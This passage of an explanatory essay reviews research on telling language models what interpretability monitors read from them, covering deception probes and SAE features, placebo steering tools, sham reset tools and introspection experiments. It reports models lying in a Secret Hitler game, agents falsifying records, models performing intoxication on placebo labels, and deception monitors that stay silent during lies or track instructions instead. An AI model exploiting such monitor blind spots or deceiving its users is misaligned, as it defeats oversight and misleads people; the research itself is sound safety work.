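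If deception features work the same way, a high reading on the user's words is weak evidence about the Assistant's honesty, because the feature may be active only because those words involve a scam. A reading just before the reply is more informative, but the reply could still be a warning or dialogue for the crooked salesman. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other concepts, though they tested only emotions.

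*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, replayed records of Gemini agents at work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations picked out the records in which Gemini had falsified something. Its AUROC was 0.979, which means that it would rank a random record with falsification above a random one without it about 98% of the time. GLM had only read the records, so telling it "Your falsification probe is active" would have been accurate but would have wrongly implied that GLM had falsified something itself.

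### Readings taken during a lie

The opposite error occurs when a deception feature stays inactive while a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. They gave each model a made-up transcript of five rounds and part of a sixth, in which it was secretly the Fascist Leader. The other players then asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

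DeLeeuw and colleagues examined labeled SAE features in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. Features for "deception and betrayal," "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The inactivity of the others is surprising even if they respond only to the topic of deception, because the rules of the game discuss lying at length. However, an appendix describes the betrayal and political falsehood features as "consistently flagged," so the paper's account of them is unclear.

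The researchers also steered more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game about snails and slugs. Turning a deception feature all the way down didn't stop the model from claiming to be a snail, while turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it also badly damaged the model's coherence. Just one feature could make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly, and its label, "People falling for deception or trickery," describes the victims of deception.

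The samples were small, between 2 and 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, and Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether such role-play counts as strategic deception. The results are therefore better evidence that these particular labels are unreliable than that models don't represent their own lies anywhere.

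Researchers can also train a probe on labeled examples instead of hoping that an SAE contains the right feature. But the probe may learn to recognize the instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often that would look like success. If $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which a model lies under honest and deceptive instructions, and each instruction appears equally often, then the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

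$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, a probe that perfectly detects only the instruction would be right about lying 75% of the time. In the paper's control, the researchers inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies, and the probes still separated the two instructions.

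Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when the researchers put true and false answers after the same character description, so that the description could not reveal which answer was true. Some probes were tracking obedience instead of truth. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]." A probe that tracks obedience rates the wrong sum as more truthful. All eight probes failed at least one such test, but a new probe that the researchers trained with these problems in mind passed them all.

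A feature or probe for one kind of deception may miss another. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) treats fabrication and omission separately and cites earlier evidence that models can represent different types of deception differently. For example, a model could falsely tell a laptop buyer that the warranty covers everything, which is fabrication, or fail to mention a faulty battery, which is omission. A monitor built from examples of false statements might not detect the omission.

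*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that probes can detect deception a model never puts into words. In one test, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled up to 16 responses, looking for one that kept the original answer and one that followed the hint. Both responses have the same prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting a suspicious prompt. But the probe might be detecting agreement with the hint rather than deception. The hint could also have changed the model's mind, in which case the new answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues found prompts that did seem to change what a model believed.

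### A reading that confirms itself

Disclosure adds a problem that these experiments don't have, because the disclosure mentions deception. Suppose the model detects that the small print contradicts the headline, and its deception feature becomes active. The software inserts "Your deception feature is active." If the word "deception" keeps the feature active, the next reading is also high, and the software inserts the sentence again. The log then appears to show a model that became or stayed deceptive after the disclosure, even though its advice to the user about the battery may have been flawless.

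Each later reading would then be worth even less as evidence than an ordinary repeated label, because the first disclosure caused it.

Ignoring the readings on the disclosure's own words wouldn't fully solve this. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages in which a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then mentions an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the readings on those identical words still differed. A disclosure could likewise raise the readings on the model's advice even if the advice stayed the same.

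One way to check whether the disclosure itself raised the feature's activation is to save the advice, delete the disclosure from the transcript and run the model over what remains. If the activation falls back, the disclosure was responsible for the rise. If it stays high, something in the advice is activating the feature, but that could be a warning about the seller or the sentence "I'm not deceiving you." Only reading the advice can show whether the model acted on the disclosure. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about features for dangerous AI, which a model might use when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

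### What an accurate disclosure would have to say

To be accurate, a disclosure has to separate the measurement from the name, say where in the conversation the feature was active, and give some idea of how often such a reading goes with actual deception. With invented details, it might read:

> While you were processing the user's last message, feature 4,120 was above its threshold. An automatic labeler named it "deception" after reading passages that activate it. The feature also responds to text about deception, to suspicion of other people and to fiction. In tests on similar conversations, about one alert in five involved a model deceiving its user.

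The results in *AgentDecept* suggest that the figure of one in five is not especially pessimistic. At one threshold, its falsification probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive records and raised a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns. Suppose a monitor has about the same rates per conversation, and the model deceives its user in 1 conversation out of 100. In 10,000 conversations, the monitor would catch 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 22% of its alerts would be right. A stricter threshold would lower that share to about 16%. With false alarms at 1%, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive records, so the monitor would raise 19 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

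Including the error rate could change how a model responds, because a label alone gives it no way to judge the detector's reliability. The model may or may not also be able to check the alert against its own state. But the longer message mentions deception three times, which could increase priming and raise the next reading further. "Feature 4,120 was above its threshold" avoids both problems and is just as accurate, but the model wouldn't know what to correct.

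## Models told they had been altered when nothing was changed

When a model changes its behavior after an accurate reading, the cause could be the name in the reading or the internal state it describes. A sham label, which names a state the model isn't in, separates the two. Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, came closest to testing one in *Machinic Psychopharmacology*. They gave two open-weight models tools for steering themselves, and in one arm of the experiment the tools did nothing.

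### Forty vectors with names

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Black and Bloom built 40 steering vectors from short stories. They followed the method Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions, except that their baseline was neutral stories. The vectors represent emotions such as "calm" and "melancholic," habits of mind such as "focused" and "creative," real drugs such as caffeine and LSD, and fictional drugs. The last four represent "honest," "sycophantic," the Golden Gate Bridge and goblins.

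In the free-play task, the model was told to explore however it wanted and had no problem to solve. It could call one tool to take a vector, choosing the name and dose, and another to clear the effects. In early versions, models often took doses so large that they could no longer call the clearing tool, so Black and Bloom added a monitor called the "trip sitter." It cleared the steering the first time the model's text degraded and ended the session the second time.

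The researchers presented the vectors as drugs, as cognitive aids or simply as vectors. Each framing had a placebo arm with the same names and tools. When a model in this arm took "sycophantic," the software accepted the call but did not change the activations. The context then falsely implied that the model's state had shifted toward sycophancy.

This is close to a sham disclosure, except that the model asked for the change and the tool's message reports an alteration instead of a measurement. The work is also rough, done mostly in two or three days at a hackathon, and Black and Bloom describe the code as "fairly heavily vibe coded," meaning that AI wrote much of it with little human checking.

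Sauers and colleagues had run a similar experiment in April 2026 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Kimi could steer one of its own SAE features, compare how it felt with and without the steering, and score its emotional state from 0 to 100.

### When the tool did nothing

Black and Bloom report that models in the placebo arm frequently "feign intoxication in a very human way." They illustrate this with selected excerpts and give no rate. The excerpts show that a model can write as if a vector had affected it when it has only seen the vector's name and called the tool. They don't show how often this happened, or whether "sycophantic" had any such effect.

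The evidence also doesn't justify the word "feign." A model that recognizes that nothing has happened and pretends otherwise could write the same paragraph about feeling its thoughts dissolve as a model that believes the tool's confirmation.

Both models chose the vectors "creative," "focused" and "curious" most often, each about twice as often as any other vector. The 8B model also chose negative vectors, such as "melancholic" and "dissociated," and their share of its choices was roughly three times as high under real steering as in the placebo arm. When Black and Bloom shuffled the "real" and "placebo" tags across sessions, a difference that large almost never appeared (p < 10⁻⁴). For the 32B model, they found no detectable difference between the arms (p = 0.40).

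So the names alone did not reproduce the 8B model's choices. Black and Bloom don't know why the model tended toward negative vectors when the steering was real. It might prefer them, or it might be testing whether positive and negative vectors cancel out. The order in which the two models took vectors also has more than one possible explanation. After "anhedonic" (unable to feel pleasure), they took "blissful" nearly four times as often as its overall popularity would predict, which looks like an attempt to correct the effect. But after "dissociated," they took "ego_death" nearly six times as often as expected, which looks like an attempt to deepen it. These figures are based on 10 and 6 cases, respectively.

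A less interesting explanation is that steering made the 8B model's choices more random. A model choosing names at random would pick a negative vector 38% of the time. The 8B model's placebo share must have been lower than that, because a share of 38% or more could not roughly triple without passing 100%. More random choices would therefore have raised the share, whatever the vectors felt like or did. Steering along random directions would test this, but Black and Bloom compared real steering only with no steering.

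The 32B result is harder to interpret. The model's choices would be the same in both arms if it chose entirely by name, but a modest effect of steering could also have gone undetected.

Comparing these two arms measures the effect of the steering but not the effect of the names, because the names appear in both. Medical trials have the same limitation. Comparing a drug with a sugar pill shows what the drug adds, but measuring the effect of the sugar pill requires a third group that gets no treatment. Here, the third group would use a tool with a neutral name that also did nothing.

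### Hiding the name

Black and Bloom also ran a test in which the model could not see what it was taking. It works as follows:

1. The software writes a conversation in which the model takes a vector labeled only "d1." An empty pair of braces stands in for anything the model might have said.
2. The software steers the network as it processes those messages, then switches the steering off.
3. The model has to say which vector it took, choosing from ten names with descriptions. Its score is the probability it assigns to the correct answer, so guessing would score about 10%.
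4. The software asks again after removing the traces of steering from the model's cache, where the network stores its computations on earlier tokens for use on later ones.

The words in the conversation are the same both times, so any difference in the scores has to come from the traces in the cache. When the prompt included an introspection primer, a short essay arguing that language models can detect their own states, the 32B model scored 14.3 points higher with the traces than without them. Without the primer, the gap was about 10 points. Black and Bloom report a gap of 8.2 points for the 8B model in their summary but don't say which prompt they used. The primer added only 1.6 points for that model, so its gap is much smaller than 14.3 points with either prompt.

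Scores without the traces were close to chance. Even the 32B model with the primer assigned only about 24% probability to the correct answer. This was under favorable conditions, because Black and Bloom had set each vector's default strength by running a small version of the guessing test and choosing the value at which accuracy peaked before the text degraded.

Hiding the name matters because a visible name can explain almost any report. If a model takes "calm" and writes that it feels calmer, it may be detecting a change or it may have read the word "calm." The free-play task and the blinded test together cover all four combinations:

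| | Steering applied | Nothing applied |
|---|---|---|
| **Name shown** | Free play with real steering | Free play with a placebo |
| **Name hidden** | Blinded test, traces kept | Blinded test, traces removed |

The braces also keep the model from working out what the vector does by reading its own prose. In a separate version, the model wrote freely under steering and then described the vector's effect. Removing the traces from the cache made almost no difference in that version, probably because the model could already infer the effect from what it had written.

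No arm gave the model a false name, such as "focused" for a vector that made it melancholic, so the effects of the name and the traces can't be compared directly. In the placebo excerpts, the model put on an entire performance in response to a name alone, while the traces only raised its score on a multiple-choice question. If that difference holds up on a common scale, the name in a disclosure would probably affect the model more than the state it describes.

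The results varied a good deal between vectors. For the 32B model with the primer, the traces added an average of 16 to 20 points for emotions, habits of mind and most of the drugs. They added only about 5 points for a set of invented drugs and for the group containing "honest" and "sycophantic". That group also includes goblins, which gained almost nothing, so "honest" and "sycophantic" may have gained more than the group's average. The 8B model recognized positive vectors much better than negative ones, with an average gain of 14 points for positive vectors and 5 for negative ones. Both patterns are bad for disclosure, since a safety monitor would mostly report traits such as dishonesty and sycophancy.

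### Choosing without a name

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave OLMo-2-32B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, a task much like free play. They told the model that an "adjustment" to its internals was in effect but hid the adjustment's name. The adjustment was a vector for positive or negative feeling, or a random direction. The model could call one tool to apply it and another to clear it from the next response. Berg and Kaiser ran 200 conversations per condition, and the model had eight chances to use the tools in each conversation.

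The model cleared a full-strength negative vector on about 35% of turns and a half-strength one on about 21%. It cleared random directions on about 7% of turns and positive vectors on 4–5%. No names were given, so they can't explain these differences. The low rate for random directions makes it unlikely that the model was reacting to disruption in general, but it could have been responding to its own gloomy prose, which remained in the context.

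In one conversation, OLMo wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and so couldn't say how things were going, but it called the clearing tool in the same turn. Someone reading only its self-report would have missed the change that showed in the tool call.

OLMo removed negative steering, whereas Qwen3-8B chose more of it. These results don't contradict each other, since the models and tools differed, but they are a reason not to treat Qwen3-8B's choices as evidence that models in general like feeling bad.

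### Playing drunk

Models learn from text that contains many accounts of people drinking or taking LSD, so a model that has just asked for LSD can easily continue the story by acting intoxicated. The placebo performances may therefore be ordinary role-play, with no change in how the model represents the Assistant. Presenting the vectors as cognitive aids or plain vectors should give the model less of a familiar story to follow. If the performances were as common under those framings, they would be harder to dismiss as role-play, but nobody can make that comparison without the rates.

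Doudkin (2025), in *LLMs on Drugs*, took the drug framing further by measuring performance. Doudkin used a one-sentence prompt to tell GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it was on a drug, then gave it multiple-choice science questions without tools or steering. The model got 45 of 100 questions right with a sober prompt, compared with 30 when told it was on cannabis, 21 on cocaine, 19 on LSD and 10 on alcohol.

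The sentence clearly changed what the model did on questions that had nothing to do with drugs. But the model seems to have had more trouble finishing its answers than understanding the questions. In the alcohol condition, 60 of the 100 replies never gave an answer letter, compared with 21 in the sober condition, and Doudkin counted these as wrong. The model often began reasoning correctly but never chose an option. Among the replies with a letter, 57% were right in the sober condition and 25% in the alcohol condition, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Even this gap may be partly an artifact, since the scoring program could take the first option letter it found in a rambling reply.

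The sentences also described how to behave: loose and conversational on alcohol, overconfident on cocaine. A model that rambles after such a prompt may just be following it. Doudkin's experiment is good evidence that telling a model it is in some state can affect its unrelated work, but it doesn't show whether the model believed the claim or only adopted the style described.

Models may not act altered when they are only asked whether something has changed. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, gave small Llama and Qwen models neutral tasks, then asked whether anything about their state had changed. One version of the question said that researchers might have intervened. Unmodified models asked this version reported a change less than 1% of the time. This suggests that mentioning an intervention isn't enough to produce the placebo performances, and that they needed a definite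 name, a tool call or both. However, Ferrara's models almost never reported real interventions either, so they may answer "nothing" by default.

### A reset button that resets nothing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested a sham alteration that did not involve drugs, and included the neutral comparison that Black and Bloom's experiment lacks. Four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. They could also call a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to "a neutral processing state," but it only sent back a message that the reset was complete. With every tool call, the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7.

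After a reset, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average. Ratings fell about 1.4 to 1.5 points for Claude, Gemini and Grok, and 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had reported little distress to begin with. Another tool, which also did nothing for the task, checked whether the system was running. Ratings fell much less after that check, and Claude's didn't fall at all. The main difference between the tools was their wording, so this is good evidence that a false description of an internal change can alter a model's self-report.

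The tool's description told the models to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain," which may also have led them to report high distress just before a reset. That could explain part of the drop but probably not all of it, because Claude's average rating over whole sessions was also lower with the reset tool (3.01) than with the status check (3.65).

Szeider also varied the tool's description and its reply separately. A description that promised relief produced the full effect even when the reply was neutral. The reply alone had no effect on GPT-5.1 but worked about as well as the description on Gemini. A disclosure is more like the reply than the description, because it reports something that has supposedly already happened. If the result carries over, an operator's explanation of what a monitor detects could influence the model as much as the readings do.

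In another condition, the system prompt told the models that words such as "strain" and "baseline" were cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still reported relief after a reset, despite this explicit instruction, which counts against simple obedience as the explanation. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

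Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, or the description may have changed their processing and they reported that change accurately, like a patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill. The ratings can't show which is right. The models' work on the task couldn't reveal an effect on performance either, because no submission could succeed in any of the 200 sessions.

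### The missing test of sycophancy

In about 1,000 sessions of school math problems, neither of Black and Bloom's models took a steering vector when it was optional. When they had to take one, the 8B model's accuracy fell by up to 42 points, while the 32B model's barely changed. The steering was actually applied, so these results don't measure the effect of a name alone.

In a more stressful version, a simulated user rejected every answer, correct or not, for five rounds. The 8B model took a vector in up to 68% of these sessions, most often when the user was sarcastic, and the 32B model did so in under 10%. The 8B model's second most common choice was "dumbed_down," which it had almost never taken in free play.

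The model also sometimes accepted the label "honest." In one excerpt, it did so after the user doubted its claim that a problem was impossible, and then it repeated the claim slightly more starkly. The named trait came just before matching behavior in ordinary work, as might happen if the model were acting on the label. But this was one excerpt, the model was actually being steered, and the user's objection could have prompted a firmer answer anyway.

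Nobody ran the equivalent test with a sham "sycophantic" label. The online archive for *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026) lists data on the vectors that models chose, their work on tasks and their guesses in the blinded test, but no scores for sycophancy. Free play is poorly suited to measuring sycophancy, because the model has no user to please and no inconvenient fact to leave out. If a model took the sham "sycophantic" label and began gushing about everything, it would be performing sycophancy. To test uptake, researchers would then have to show the model the two laptop offers, have the user say that they already loved the expensive one, and check whether the model still mentioned the battery.

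## Whether a model can check a label against its own state

A false label would do less harm if the model could compare it with its own state and reject it. Black and Bloom's blinded test suggested that traces of steering can affect which name a model picks from a list. Checking a label is harder, because the model would have to find the relevant state among everything else it is computing, distinguish deception from, say, suspicion of a seller, and rely on the result over a confident statement in its context. Nobody appears to have tested this with feature labels, but researchers have altered models' activations and asked the models what happened. They have also given models scores measured from their own activations without explaining the scores.

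### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced concept injection, in which an experimenter steers a model toward a concept while asking it about its own state. The main version works as follows:

1. To get a direction for a word such as "bread," the experimenter records the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for 100 other words.
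2. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, the software adds the direction from just before this question until the end of the reply.
4. A second model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before naming the concept, and then names it correctly.

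The order matters because a steered model tends to mention the concept anyway. If it wrote about bread first, it could infer from its own reply that it had been steered.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, though their true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. When Lindsey injected the same concepts and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the models said yes no more often than they did without the injection, so the result was not due to a general readiness to say yes.

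The wording of the question mattered, though. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of its replies in 50 injection trials suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Lindsey requires a self-description to be grounded, meaning that it would have differed if the internal state had differed. This test is also useful for a model's response to a label. Suppose a monitor correctly reports that a deception feature is active, and the model agrees. The model is right, but it might have agreed even if the feature had been inactive. Agreeing with a true label is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge unless the model also rejects false ones.

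The ability to notice an injection probably wouldn't help a model check a label for an ordinary active feature. Lindsey suggests that models may detect activations that don't fit the context. An injected thought about bread doesn't fit a conversation about an experiment, but an active deception feature does fit when the model is reading small print that contradicts a headline. An anomaly detector wouldn't flag that feature, whether the label that followed was true or false.

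Critics have argued that the results may show only this kind of anomaly detection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still counts it as introspection, provided that the report is grounded, relies on an internal route and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. For a model that receives a label, the definition matters less than how much the model can detect, because a signal that something is unusual isn't enough by itself to show whether "deception" or some other label is correct.

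### Words the model did not choose

In another of Lindsey's tests, the model has to decide whether a word was its own. The experimenter shows it a sentence, asks what word comes to mind, and then writes an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread." When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually says it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the "bread" direction while the model read the original sentence. The model became more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up an explanation for why it had come to mind.

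Injecting the matching concept had more effect than injecting a random one. Injecting the matching concept only during the follow-up question, after the planted answer, did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its earlier activations, as well as judging how odd the word looks in the text.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to checking a claim about oneself. It gives some reason to hope that a model would reject "You were trying to deceive the user" if nothing in its earlier activations matched. But the check could also fail, because the model treated the presence of a concept as evidence of its own intention. In a chat about a misleading laptop offer, activations related to deception may well be present before the model is given any label, so a model using the same check could accept a false label and then make up a motive. Lindsey leaves open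 whether models attach an internal state to the Assistant in particular, as opposed to the user or someone else in the conversation.

The failed late injection is mildly reassuring. If labels work the same way, the word "deception" in the disclosure would come too late to be evidence of an earlier intention. But the test involved single words that the model appeared to have said, and a trait such as dishonesty may be harder to check.

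### Sensing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model falsely claimed to detect one in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models were much worse at identifying the concept. At the best layer for naming, Qwen named it correctly in 13.9% of replies and Llama in 12.9%.

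"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the content should make wrong guesses that resemble the right answer. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. Their grader weakens this argument because it counted closely related words as correct, which removed most near misses from the wrong answers. But even with this generous grading, the models rarely identified the concept.

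The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared around the 12th word of the reply on average, and correct ones between about the 15th and the 43rd, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the injected concept far less, especially for injections in later layers. Continued steering seems to have gradually pulled the reply toward the right word after Qwen had already answered yes.

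To see what a suggestion would do, Lederman and Mahowald changed an earlier line in the conversation. Instead of replying "Ok." to the instructions, the model now appeared to reply with the injected word, such as "Bread." The suggestion helped with naming more than with detection:

| Largest gain at any layer | Detecting a thought | Naming it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% to 34.1% | 6.1% to 23.8% |
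| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% to 36.5% | 8.1% to 17.4% |

With the suggested word but no injection, neither model ever claimed to detect anything.

A feature label is a stronger suggestion. A model that detects something unusual may adopt a name it finds in the context, whether or not that name is correct. The suggested word in this experiment always matched the injection, so the results don't show how often models would accept a wrong one. But a content-agnostic detector would give the model no basis for noticing that an automatic labeler had named a feature badly.

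More encouragingly, a stray word didn't make either model report a change that hadn't happened. But nobody had told the models that the word described their state, as a disclosure would.

Steering also made Qwen more willing to accept strange claims in general. At one layer and strength, 29% of its replies said it could feel hands, and 16.3% said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real. At many layers, though, the steered models were about as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had.

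In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the layers with a large gap between "you" and "another model" prompts as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this when long prompts about the model itself also produced few detections. Prompt length, more than whom the prompt was about, seemed to explain much of the gap.

If unusual activations make a model more likely to agree with odd claims, a monitor that reports only unusually high readings would tend to give the model labels when it is least able to judge them. This is a guess, because injected directions may be much more disruptive than ordinary high readings.

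### An explanation that changes the answer

A model's answer about its own state can depend heavily on what it has just read about such states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, then switched the steering off and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They kept the text the same with and without the injection and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes."

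In the main condition, the opening message stated that "a concept has been injected," even when none had been. When the model got no further explanation, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% when the statement was true and 0.2% when it was false. Someone who saw only the false cases might have concluded that the model was checking its state and correctly rejecting the claim.

The researchers then added an introspection primer, much like the one in Black and Bloom's blinded test. It explained how information from earlier text can reach later computations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. If an injection is as likely as not, Bayes' rule gives the value of each answer:

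| Background text | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.2% | 60% | 50% |
| Introspection primer | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 38% |

Without the primer, a model's denial doesn't change the probability that there was an injection. The primer makes a yes strong evidence of an injection, but a no is still only weak evidence against one. An operator who hoped the model would reject false labels would be relying on its denials, which are the weaker evidence.

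Other texts of about the same length helped much less when the prompt described the injection correctly, so length alone doesn't explain the primer's effect. But the primer worked at least as well with a false description. Accuracy was 84% when the prompt said that the researcher had altered the model's weights through training, compared with 70% for the correct description. (Accuracy is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.) The model could sometimes tell that something had happened, but apparently not what kind of intervention it was.

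Some texts made the answers worse. After a poetic text about attention, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% with nothing injected, and an actual injection lowered that probability. The primer that helped this model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Explaining how a monitor works before showing its labels might therefore make some models' judgment worse, even if it improves others'.

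The final answer can also leave out information that the network contains. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. In the best of 24 combinations of prompts and texts, a late layer contained enough information to pick out "truth" from nine concepts 86% of the time, but it never picked out "cats" or "bread."

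This appears to conflict with content-agnostic detection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such readings show that the effects of steering persist but not that the model recognizes them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit. An experimenter might be able to read "truth" from the activations even if the model couldn't use that information to dispute a label.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also discuss a 2026 finding by Singh and colleagues that models that reproduce the detection result cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. Disclosing a label to a model changes its input, so a model that then looked for signs of deception might find the effect of reading the word "deception" and take it as confirmation of the label.

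### Why the default answer is no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the source of these denials in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has disturbed the network. "Evidence carriers" become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress the same set of gates.

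To test this, the researchers injected concepts but set the main gates back to their usual activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and measured how well it could name the concept. Naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms, as the experiment with suggested words also indicated.

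The switch develops mainly in post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the false alarms disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. But post-training also seems to make models report changes too rarely. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

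A model that flatly denies a deception label may be giving this default answer. The refusal experiment suggests that developers could make it more likely to report its state, but it would then also raise some false alarms. Even perfect detection would not show whether "deception" was the right name for the feature.

False alarms also depend on the format of the conversation. Gemma raised none in the ordinary chat format or in several plain-text versions of it, but it began to report injected thoughts that weren't there when the prompt made the AI a character named Bob or asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state. On the persona account, this is a problem for disclosure, because a label that led the model to treat the conversation as a story about a deceptive machine might also make the model worse at checking whether the label was true.

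### Checking the text instead

A model can also look for mistakes in what it has already written, which requires no special access to its activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior that at first looks like internal resistance to steering. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday subjects while steering it toward unrelated features. In one example, the model was explaining how to calculate probability but began to write about standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still on.

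The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials, so the steering caused the restarts. But the model might have detected either the steering itself or that its answer was about the wrong subject.

To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered replies in which the model had corrected itself, put them at the start of new replies, and let the model continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering seemed to hinder it.

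The researchers scored how relevant the steered model's writing was in 447 of these episodes under three conditions. It scored 8.7 when starting from nothing, 30.4 after a ready-made passage on the right topic, and 54.5 after its own correction. The presence of relevant text accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and the rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from some internal mechanism. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by 25%, which is consistent with an internal contribution but doesn't establish that the model detects steering.

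For checking a disclosed label, what the model has written may be more useful than internal evidence. A model told that its deception feature is active could reread its advice about the laptop, compare it with the small print, and see whether it answered honestly or left out the battery. The user could make the same comparison. But if the disclosure comes before the model has given any advice, the model has nothing to reread. A false statement about a warranty is also much harder to spot than a paragraph about sitting and standing in an answer about probability.

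A prompt can encourage this kind of checking. McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and return to the question whenever the model noticed that it was drifting. The share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, but each restart was about as likely to succeed as before. A deception label might similarly make a model reread its advice more often without making it better at finding the problem, although a label, unlike their prompt, doesn't include an instruction.

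### Readings returned as scores

Instead of asking a model about an artificial change, researchers can test whether it learns to recognize readings of its ordinary activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live signal from their own brain and try to change it. They gave models sentences about moral and immoral conduct. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get $\bar{h}$, projected the result onto a chosen direction $w$, and turned it into a score of 0 or 1:

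$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar{h} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

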